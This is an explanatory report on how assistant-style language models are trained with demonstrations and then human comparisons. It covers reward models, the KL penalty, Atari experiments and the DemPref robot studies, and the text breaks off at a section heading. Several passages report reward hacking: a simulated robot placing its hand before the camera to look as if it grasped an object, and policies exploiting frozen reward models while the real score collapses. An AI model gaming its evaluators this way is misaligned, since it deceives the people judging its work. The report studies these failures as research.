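# Demonstrations first, then comparisons: the training recipe behind assistant-style language models

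## Demonstrations, comparisons and the parts of the recipe

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour rather than on a reward written by a programmer. In AI assistants, it is usually the second of two stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate answers that people wrote (the demonstration stage). They then collect people's choices between the model's own answers, fit a scoring network to those choices, and train the model to score well (the preference stage). OpenAI used this recipe for InstructGPT, released in January 2022, and for ChatGPT at the end of that year. Researchers had developed the parts of the recipe over the preceding five years, mostly on Atari games, simulated robots and text summarisation. Researchers have since asked why the stages come in this order and whether developers need both.

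### What a pretrained model does

The recipe starts with a pretrained language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). For any stretch of text, the network gives a probability to every token that might come next. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

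Pretraining does not favor helpful text over other text. Questions on web pages often appear in lists, so another question is a good continuation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France, which a pretrained model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. He also shows how the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output begins with the right name, then drifts through state governors, gambling law and facts about the calendar.

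In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more story assignments. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave Axios a similar example in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that if someone asks GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce text on relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how a random web page would continue.

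These failures don't show that the ability is missing. Ouyang and colleagues chose their prompts to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 answered one of them, a question about a piece of code, about half the time. A user can also make an answer more likely by wording the prompt so that an answer is the most likely continuation, for instance by putting "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. OpenAI described its training in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, and pointed out that this training used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining. Lambert thinks that view fits such light training better than the far heavier training that developers now apply to frontier models.

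### Showing and judging

A demonstration is an example, produced by a person, of the wanted behaviour. A comparison is a person's judgement of which of two or more outputs is better.

A person who wants a system to keep pace with the other cars in a driving game, instead of overtaking them, can give it demonstrations or comparisons. To give a demonstration, the person plays the game that way while a program records each screen and the move the player made. To give a comparison, the person watches two short clips of the system's driving and picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected comparisons for this behaviour in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their clips lasted one to two seconds, and the judges could also mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare. Across their experiments, contractors typically took three to five seconds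 per judgement.

A text task might be to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. A demonstrator has to write that sentence, while a judge only has to choose between two answers. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert pairs an answer that attributes the colour to air molecules scattering short blue wavelengths more strongly with one that attributes it to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff".

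A demonstrator must therefore be able to do the task, while a judge only has to recognise good work. For some tasks this gap is enormous. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Hardly anyone could steer it through a backflip, but almost anyone can tell whether it did one. The gap is narrower with text, though Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, argue that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, especially when the aim is a quality such as tone or politeness, which has no single correct form. Judging still takes knowledge. A judge who has never heard of light scattering may pick the better sentence about the sky only because it sounds more learned.

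Demonstrations also convey more information than comparisons. A written answer specifies hundreds of tokens in order, while a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit. The choice is also of little use when both answers are very bad. A judge shown two clips of a car spinning on the spot, for example, has no basis for preferring either. This is a first, informal reason to begin with demonstrations. Lambert makes the same point in practical terms, writing that effective RLHF needs a strong starting point.

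### The formulas

Both stages adjust a policy, meaning the system under training seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible action or next token. The demonstration stage, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), lowers the imitation loss:

$$L_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstrated answer of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is all the adjustable numbers in the network. The logarithm is natural. A token that the policy gave a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the loss, whereas a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes hardest on the tokens in the person's answer that the policy rated least likely. Lambert notes that this is the pretraining loss, except that developers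 leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than prompts. For a game, $x$ would be the screen and $y_t$ the player's move.

The imitation loss does not measure quality. It trains the model to reproduce a demonstration's clumsy sentences as much as its good ones, and it gives no credit for an equally good answer in different words.

The preference stage needs such a measure, and comparisons don't supply one directly, since a judge gives a choice and not a number. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

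$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person who sees prompt $x$ prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

If the first answer scores 1 point more than the second, the chance that a person prefers the first is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, which is 1/1.37, or 73%. With a difference of 2 points, $e^{-2}$ is 0.14 and the chance rises to 88%. Equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. As with Elo, only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every answer's score changes no prediction.

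A reward model is a network that developers train to produce these scores. In text they usually take a language model, remove its final layer and put in one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network's parameters $\phi$ to lower this loss over all the comparisons they have collected:

$$L_{\text{reward}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "loser"). The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below. Christiano and colleagues used the same formula for clips from a game, scoring each clip as the sum of the rewards that the network predicts for its individual moments.

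Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It assumes that a judge's error rate falls toward zero as the gap between two answers' scores widens. Real judges also make mistakes on easy cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted preference at 95%. The model also gives each answer only one score, so it can't separate doubt from disagreement. If 73% of people firmly prefer a blunt answer and 27% just as firmly prefer a gentle one, the fitted difference is 1 point, the same as if everyone were unsure and chose the blunt answer 73% of the time.

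With a reward model in hand, developers optimise the policy by reinforcement learning, that is, by letting it act and making the actions that earned a high reward more probable. The objective they maximise carries a deduction, the KL penalty:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

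The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts $x$ from a collection $D$ and over answers $y$ that the current policy generates. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of a model, usually the one produced by the demonstration stage. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical.

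Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference policy to produce an answer, the penalty reduces the reward by 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23 points. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small shifts add up. If fifty tokens are each twice as probable as under the reference policy, the penalty is 3.5 points.

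Without a penalty, the policy can drift into text that nobody has judged, where the reward model's scores may be worthless. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, shows the result of one such run, in which the model was trained to continue a passage of fiction with a given sentiment. It produced strings of the same few words, such as "easily easily easily". A reference policy trained on ordinary prose gives such a string a tiny probability, which makes the logarithm, and therefore the penalty, very large. In theory, the best policy under the penalised objective is the reference policy reweighted towards high-scoring answers.

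Reinforcement learning for language models usually has shorter episodes than other reinforcement learning. In the standard version, the policy receives a prompt, writes one answer and receives one reward for the whole answer, and then the episode ends. A robot, by contrast, may act and respond to changes in its surroundings thousands of times in one episode.

### Step by step, and how to count the steps

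Put together for a language model, the recipe runs as follows.

1. Developers gather prompts, people write answers to them, and the developers fine-tune the pretrained model on these demonstrations with the imitation loss.
2. The fine-tuned model generates several answers to each of a further set of prompts. People rank them, and the developers fit the reward model to the rankings. In InstructGPT's case labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and since every pair within a ranking is a comparison, one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 of them.
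3. The policy, which starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, answers more prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, in most early work proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy under the KL penalty. This step needs no new human labels.

Developers can then go back, collect comparisons on the improved policy's answers and repeat the second and third steps.

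The later steps reuse the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. In InstructGPT, it supplied most of the answers that people compared. OpenAI also built the reward model from it and used it as both the policy's starting point and the reference for the penalty. Dropping the demonstration stage would require another model for each of these roles.

Writers count the stages of this recipe in different ways. This report counts two, according to the kind of human teaching used, with demonstrations in the "demonstration stage" and comparisons in the "preference stage". The well-known diagram in the InstructGPT paper has three steps because it splits the preference stage into fitting the reward model and optimising the policy. Statisticians also use the term "two-stage RLHF", which Liu and colleagues define as reward modelling followed by policy optimisation. Both of those stages fall within the preference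 stage, so their count leaves out the demonstrations that come before it.

| What happens | Human teaching | In the InstructGPT diagram | In "two-stage RLHF" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on written answers | Demonstrations | Step 1 | Precedes both stages |
| Fitting the reward model | Comparisons | Step 2 | First stage |
| Optimising the policy | None that is new | Step 3 | Second stage |

Lambert divides present-day post-training, meaning everything that follows pretraining, into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards come from a program, such as one that checks the answer to a math problem, and the InstructGPT diagram has no equivalent.

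### Two older lines

Both halves of the recipe began outside language modeling. Christiano and colleagues trace their method to research that taught systems from preferences over trajectories, which are records of what a system observed and did. Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014) elicited preferences between whole trajectories and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features a programmer had chosen. This was workable in control problems with four degrees of freedom. Wilson and colleagues (2012) asked about short segments instead, though the "human" answers in their experiments came from a statistical model. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) treated the general problem of reinforcement learning with preferences in place of numerical rewards. Until 2017, nobody had made this approach work with deep neural networks on tasks as complex as an Atari game.

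The other line of work put imitation before reinforcement learning but kept a hand-written reward. AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against versions of itself, with victory as the reward. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations, which Hester and colleagues published in 2017, learned first from recordings of people playing Atari games and then from the game's own score. The recipe for assistants follows the same order with a different reward. No rules determine how good a frog story is in the way that the rules of Go determine who has won, so OpenAI used a network fitted to people's choices.

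## Atari experiments: comparisons alone, then demonstrations first

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained policies on people's comparisons alone. Without demonstrations, every policy started from random behaviour. A year later, a team including several of them added demonstrations, which greatly improved performance in some games and worsened it in others.

### Comparisons alone

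The 2017 method runs three processes asynchronously. One uses reinforcement learning to train the policy on the reward model's current predictions. Another sends people pairs of short clips from the policy's recent behaviour to compare, and the third fits the reward model to their answers. The policy therefore keeps training while people judge, and its reward changes as their answers come in. On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that judgements of recent play carried enough weight.

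The reward model was an ensemble of three networks. Each learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss with its allowance for 10% random answers, and the policy received the average of their outputs. To focus people's time on comparisons where the reward was least certain, the program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions differed most. Their disagreement was a crude measure of uncertainty, and choosing pairs this way made the results worse on some tasks.

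Christiano and colleagues mostly chose tasks with a known score so that they could measure success, then hid the score from the policy. They blacked out the part of the Atari screen that displays it. They also suppressed the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game, since those reveal what a player should avoid. They compared the human judges with a synthetic oracle, a program that picks whichever clip earned the higher hidden score.

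On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except with a robot called Ant, where human answers did better. The contractors' instructions for Ant put standing upright first, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal.

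The seven Atari games were harder. Policies trained on synthetic labels nearly matched those trained on the true score in BeamRider and Pong. They did so more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert, and fell short in Space Invaders and Breakout. Policies trained on 5,500 human labels per game usually did about as well as those trained on synthetic labels, or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in Q\*bert and Breakout.

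A backflip has no built-in score. The same one-legged robot learned to backflip, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons that took one judge less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice in that time. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick by hand, and found the resulting flip much less elegant. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. These results are less certain than the scored ones because the researchers were the judges and the evidence is a set of videos.

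Comparisons also teach only what a judge can see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

Training a backflip can start from random behaviour, because some random tumbles look more like a backflip than others. Early results from Enduro, a racing game, suggested where this approach fails. A car that steers at random hardly ever overtakes another, so it scores almost no points, and an oracle that compares attempts only by score has little basis for ranking them. The human judges did better than the oracle because they rewarded any progress towards passing a car.

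### Why add demonstrations

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, gave two reasons for adding demonstrations to this method.

One reason to start with demonstrations is exploration. A judge can only compare things the policy has done. In Montezuma's Revenge, the explorer has to get past a series of hazards before scoring anything, and a policy that moves at random doesn't get that far. Every pair of clips then shows two failures, and comparisons can't teach the policy about a room it has never entered. A person who knows the game can demonstrate how to get there.

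Comparisons also convey little information, which Ibarz and colleagues put at a few hundred bits per hour. Their time estimates assume 750 judgements an hour. In the same setup, a player records 15 moves a second, or 54,000 an hour, each chosen from 18 possible actions. Most of those moves are predictable from the ones before, so the difference in information is smaller than the difference in counts, but it is still very large.

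### The training protocol

The protocol runs in this order:

1. An expert plays the game a few times, and a program records the screens and moves.
2. The program pretrains the policy to imitate these demonstrations.
3. The pretrained policy plays the game, and the program stores the result.
4. The program cuts random pairs of clips, 1.7 seconds each, from this initial play.
5. An annotator compares the clips in each pair, 500 pairs in the fullest version.
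6. Optionally, the program generates further comparisons from the demonstrations, without asking anyone.
7. The program trains the reward model on all the comparisons so far.
8. It pretrains the policy on the demonstrations a second time, now with rewards from the reward model.
9. The main loop then runs 500 times. In each round the policy trains in the game for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed. The program picks new pairs of clips from that play, the annotator compares them, and the reward model trains again on the enlarged set.

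The reason for pretraining twice lies in the learning algorithm, which comes from Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. Instead of giving probabilities to moves, the network estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each move $a$ in each situation $s$, meaning the total future reward the move should lead to. The policy nearly always takes the move with the highest value. Two main terms in the training loss shape these values. The first enforces consistency over time, so that a move's value comes close to the reward it earns now plus the value of the best move afterwards:

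$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $\gamma$, which is 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The second term handles imitation. It demands that the demonstrator's move $a_E$ have a higher value than any other move by a fixed margin:

$$J_E = \max_a \big[\, Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a) \,\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

The function $\ell$ is 0 for the demonstrator's move and, in Ibarz and colleagues' version, 1 for every other move. Suppose the demonstrator went left, and the network assigns a value of 2 to left and 2.5 to right. The loss is (2.5 + 1) − 2, or 1.5. If training raises left's value to 4 and right's stays at 2.5, the loss falls to zero, because left's value exceeds right's by more than the margin of 1.

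The consistency term needs a reward for every moment of every demonstration. Hester and colleagues had the game's score, but Ibarz and colleagues had only the reward model. During the first pretraining, that model is untrained and outputs small random numbers, so the consistency term adds only noise and the policy learns from the margin alone. The policy still learns enough to produce play worth comparing. This step is necessary because without it the initial clips would show random play. Once people have compared some clips and the reward model has trained on their answers, the second pretraining can use meaningful rewards in the consistency term.

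In step 6, the program labels clips automatically, on the assumption that the expert plays better than the newly pretrained policy. It pairs each clip from the initial play with a random clip from the demonstrations and records a preference for the demonstration. Five hundred human comparisons use 1,000 clips, so they yield 1,000 extra labels.

### Results by game

Ibarz and colleagues tested four setups: imitation alone, comparisons alone, demonstrations with comparisons, and demonstrations with comparisons and automatic labels. Six of their nine games came from the 2017 experiments, and the team added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because those games are hard to explore. The largest schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and the others had a half, a quarter and a sixth as many. Most labels came from the synthetic oracle. An expert game tester supplied three to nine sessions of demonstrations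 per game.

The table gives average scores after 50 million steps with 6,800 synthetic comparisons, next to the tester's own average.

| Game | Tester | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
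| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations helped most where exploration was hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the policy made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q\*bert, it did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single session, improved results significantly, and half did about as well as the full set.

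Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro. The tester played it poorly, and policies in every setup that used comparisons beat the tester's score. But the imitation term stays active and the demonstrations stay in the training data throughout training, so a policy that outplays the tester is still pulled towards the tester's moves. Two reviewers in the published NIPS reviews of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) objected to keeping the demonstrations permanently. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) blamed the margin term for policies that often end up significantly worse than the demonstrator. When Ibarz and colleagues phased the term out during training, results improved in Enduro but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

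That failed attempt limits what the experiment can show about the order of the stages. In the recipe for assistants, imitation stops after the first stage, and then only the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitation produced. In these Atari runs, imitation came first but also continued through the rest of training. Hester and colleagues also found that their agent needed the expert data after pretraining, and that on the hardest exploration games it used more of that data as training went on. The evidence for using demonstrations is therefore stronger than the evidence for using them only in the first stage.

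In Private Eye, adding comparisons to demonstrations gave much worse results than imitation alone, unless the automatic labels were also present. Ibarz and colleagues describe two weaknesses of comparisons that probably contributed. Points in this game are rare, so in many pairs neither clip earns any and the oracle reports a tie. Comparisons also don't show how much better one clip is, so 10 points against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. According to Hester and colleagues, single rewards in Private Eye range from 10 to 25,000 points.

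Ibarz and colleagues report in their abstract that their method beat imitation in 7 games, but in their results section they report that it did so in every game except Private Eye, which makes 8. According to the paper's discussion, the count of 7 is for the smallest feedback schedule, about 1,000 comparisons. The count of 8 covers the results as a whole, and in 6 of those games the method won under every condition tested.

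Imitation was a weak baseline. Hester and colleagues found that pure imitation fell short of the demonstrator in all 42 Atari games they studied. Even the combined method stayed well below the tester in six of the nine games in the table. Part of this shortfall is unrelated to comparisons, since the same learning algorithm reached only 4,640 points in Montezuma's Revenge when given the real score, while the tester reached 33,220.

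Ibarz and colleagues call their results in Pong and Enduro superhuman, but the human baseline is the one tester, who lost at Pong on average and whose best result there was 0. The policy played Pong very well, scoring 19 out of a maximum of 21, but the tester's scores were easy to beat. In both games, comparisons alone did at least as well as the combination. The average Breakout score of 85 also exceeds the tester's best, 79, though Ibarz and colleagues don't call it superhuman. Breakout scores varied a lot from run to run, depending on whether the policy discovered how to tunnel behind the wall of bricks.

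Demonstrations also took little time to record. Recording them at 15 moves a second took between 12 and 84 minutes for each game, while 6,800 comparisons took about nine hours. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. A NIPS reviewer asked whether annotators might do better to spend all their time on demonstrations. No run tested this directly, but half of the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them, so recording more of the same would probably have added little.

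### Frozen reward models

Christiano and colleagues had already tried collecting all their comparisons at the beginning. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the ball went back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely. Leike and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a reward model that assigns too much reward to situations nobody has judged.

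That experiment leaves open whether the labels came too early, before the policy had shown any good play. To test this, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from each game's best run, after it had trained on comparisons from the whole run. They froze it and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the first step, so early labels were not the explanation. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward model's predictions rose steadily during these runs while the real score collapsed, a pattern now known as reward over-optimisation.

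A reward model can guide one policy to success and still contain errors that a different policy will exploit. Ibarz and colleagues attribute some of these errors to timing. Their reward models tracked the real score well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, and in some games a policy could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. When the reward model keeps learning alongside the policy, such behavior soon appears in the clips, an annotator ranks it lower, and the next update removes the incentive. The researchers still saw temporary drops in the score with this setup, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but they saw persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

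A fixed reward model doesn't always fail, and the risk seems to vary a great deal with the game. For each game, Brown and colleagues ranked twelve recordings of mediocre play, fitted a reward model to the rankings once, and trained a policy on it with no further feedback. The policy beat the best recording in 7 of 8 Atari games and more than doubled its score in four of them. It scored zero in the eighth, Hero, where Ibarz and colleagues' frozen models also failed. When Brown and colleagues used recordings of human novices instead, their method beat the best recording in three games but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman. Their reward model for Pong came to give high reward to long games without a clear winner, much like the endless rallies of 2017, although the policy still improved on its recordings.

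### Why human labels did worse

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the setup that used both demonstrations and comparisons, with contractors in place of the oracle. The contractors' labels gave better results than the oracle's in Beamrider, similar results in most other games, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

This is partly because the contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to the synthetic labels, performance fell in Montezuma's Revenge but hardly at all in most other games.

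The rest came from judges who wanted something slightly different from what the score measures. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, which the score does not penalize, and the policy learned to be passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so at times the policy could get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. The written instructions may have contributed, since Christiano and colleagues' guide for Breakout, from the year before, listed hitting the ball with the paddle as the first thing to look for.

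The judges also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the policy seemed to be heading somewhere new. Ibarz and colleagues found that this backfired by creating "reward pits", places where the policy collected approval for repetitive, fruitless movement. In 2017, rewarding partial progress in Enduro had produced a policy that outscored the oracle, perhaps because getting closer to the next car is most of the way to passing it. In Montezuma's Revenge, a step in a promising direction is still a long way from the next reward. Demonstrations guide exploration more reliably because they show the whole route.

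### What a known score can and cannot show

The hidden score let Ibarz and colleagues run hundreds of thousands of comparisons without paying a judge, test the effect of label errors in isolation, and check a learned reward against the real one. It also exposed the failures of the frozen models, because they could plot predicted reward and actual score on the same graph. A task such as writing a story has no such score, so they could have plotted only the predicted reward, which would have risen despite the failure.

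One NIPS reviewer worried mainly about the heavy use of the oracle, and suspected that the method was mostly recovering a reward the game already had. Ibarz and colleagues compared their method with training on the true score, which did better in seven of the nine games. They consider this unfair to their method, since 6,800 comparisons cover less than 1% of the policy's experience while the true score covers all of it. But the reviewer's concern goes beyond efficiency, because the oracle applies a single goal without error. Its preferences are also known to come from a sum of rewards over time, which is the form the reward model assumes. None of this is guaranteed for people's preferences about open-ended work.

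A known score also determines in advance whose judgement is correct. A contractor who penalises death in Montezuma's Revenge is teaching the wrong goal, as measured by the game's score. In an open-ended task, the contractor's wishes would be the goal, and a policy that stood still to satisfy them would be at fault. The 2017 driving task, in which the car keeps level with the others, was open-ended, so Christiano and colleagues could report only that the car stayed almost exactly even for a substantial part of each episode and got confused when the background changed.

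The exploration argument doesn't carry over directly to language models either. In Montezuma's Revenge, comparisons fail because the policy starts with random moves, none of which lead to behavior worth preferring. A pretrained language model can already write fluent text, and some of its attempts answer the question, as some of GPT-3's did for the question about code.

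## Experiments with simulated robots and a virtual house

In the Atari experiments, demonstrations mainly trained the policy, so that annotators had sensible play to compare. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Stanford University roboticists Palan, Landolfi and colleagues instead used a demonstration to roughly estimate what a person wants, refined the estimate with comparisons, and only then trained a policy on the result. They called the method DemPref.

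In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues later changed how DemPref picks its questions and offered a proof that demonstrations should come before comparisons. The Atari results supported using demonstrations but gave much less evidence for using them first, so a proof would fill a gap.

### Narrowing down the reward

DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features a programmer has chosen. In Driver, which simulates a car on a highway, the features are the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its speed, its heading and its distance to other cars. A trajectory $\xi$ with feature totals $\Phi(\xi)$ has reward $\omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\omega$ is the list of weights. Learning what the person wants in Driver therefore means finding four numbers, which is a far smaller problem than training a neural network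 on Atari screens.

The program keeps a belief $b(\omega)$, which gives a probability to every possible setting of the weights. The demonstrations $\xi^D$ determine the starting belief:

$$b^0(\omega) \propto P(\omega)\, \exp\Big(\beta^D\, \omega \cdot \sum_{\xi^D} \Phi(\xi^D)\Big)$$

$P(\omega)$ is the belief before any teaching, which treats all weights as equally likely. The exponential raises the probability of weights under which the demonstrations score well. $\beta^D$ is how reliable the demonstrator is assumed to be, and when it is zero, the demonstrations don't change the belief.

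The program then shows the person a pair of trajectories $Q_i$, and the person picks one, $q_i$. Each answer updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b^{i+1}(\omega) \propto P(q_i \mid Q_i, \omega)\, b^i(\omega)$$

The probability on the right comes from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the program starts by assigning equal probability to two settings, cautious and hurried. People pick the slower of two merges 90% of the time under the cautious setting and 20% of the time under the hurried one. If the person picks the slower merge, the probability of the cautious setting rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

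The choice of question matters a great deal when each answer conveys at most one bit. Palan and colleagues used a rule called volume removal, which looks for pairs where the program considers each answer equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this rule has an embarrassing optimum: two identical trajectories satisfy it perfectly, though the answer then reveals nothing. They replaced it with information gain:

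$$Q_i^* = \arg\max_{Q}\; \Big[ H(q \mid Q, b^i) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim b^i}\, H(q \mid \omega, Q) \Big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even with the weights known, so it is large when the person finds the choice hard. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If half of the plausible weights strongly favour one trajectory and half strongly favour the other, the first term is 1 bit and the second is close to 0, so the gain is nearly 1 bit. Asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour yields little information, because hardly anyone could tell the difference. In tests with 27 people, participants rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier to answer.

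DemPref's demonstrations rule out some weights, so fewer questions are needed. Unlike the Atari demonstrations, they don't have to help with exploration, because the program computes the trajectories it shows from a model of how the robot moves. A bad demonstration therefore skews the program's estimate of the goal, rather than pulling the policy towards poor moves as it did in Atari.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

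Palan and colleagues first tested DemPref with simulated users whose true weights they had set. They measured the average cosine similarity between the learned weights and the true ones, which is 1 when the two agree exactly. Besides Driver, they used Lander, in which a spacecraft must land on a pad, and Fetch, in which a robot arm reaches for a goal while staying low and avoiding a box. The runs used volume removal.

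| Task | Questions needed after one demonstration | Questions needed for the same accuracy without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 | 30 |
| Lander | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch | 10 | 20 |

So one demonstration replaced 10 to 25 questions. Two more demonstrations helped further in Lander and, early in training, in Driver. In Fetch, three demonstrations worked worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for an arm and several poor ones concentrate the belief in the wrong place. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the quality of the demonstrations in Fetch.

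The researchers varied the quality of the demonstration in Driver and Lander to test a remedy called iterated correction. The program keeps the demonstration as one of the options, and the person ranks it against two new trajectories. The top-ranked option takes the demonstration's place in the next question. With the worst of 100 generated demonstrations, ordinary DemPref needed about 20 questions in Lander to reach the accuracy that iterated correction reached in 10. In Driver, ordinary DemPref needed far more than 25. The advantage of iterated correction was smaller when the researchers started from the best demonstration.

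Even skilled demonstrators can teach a program behaviour they don't want from it. Bıyık and colleagues cite Basu and colleagues (2017), whose results suggest that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. More demonstrations would only give the program more evidence for the wrong driving style, but a comparison lets the person judge the car's behaviour directly.

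Fifteen people then taught a real Fetch arm with a keyboard. Each used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions, and a system that learned a reward from five demonstrations alone. Participants thought the arm did the task better when trained with DemPref, and they preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm. The arm trained on demonstrations alone often made no attempt to reach the goal, because its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle that was closer in one of the test layouts. Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

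This is good evidence that comparisons can make up for clumsy demonstrations. But nobody in the study taught the arm by comparisons alone, so the evidence that a demonstration makes comparisons more efficient comes from simulated users. A planning algorithm that knew the true weights generated those users' demonstrations.

### The proof that demonstrations should come first

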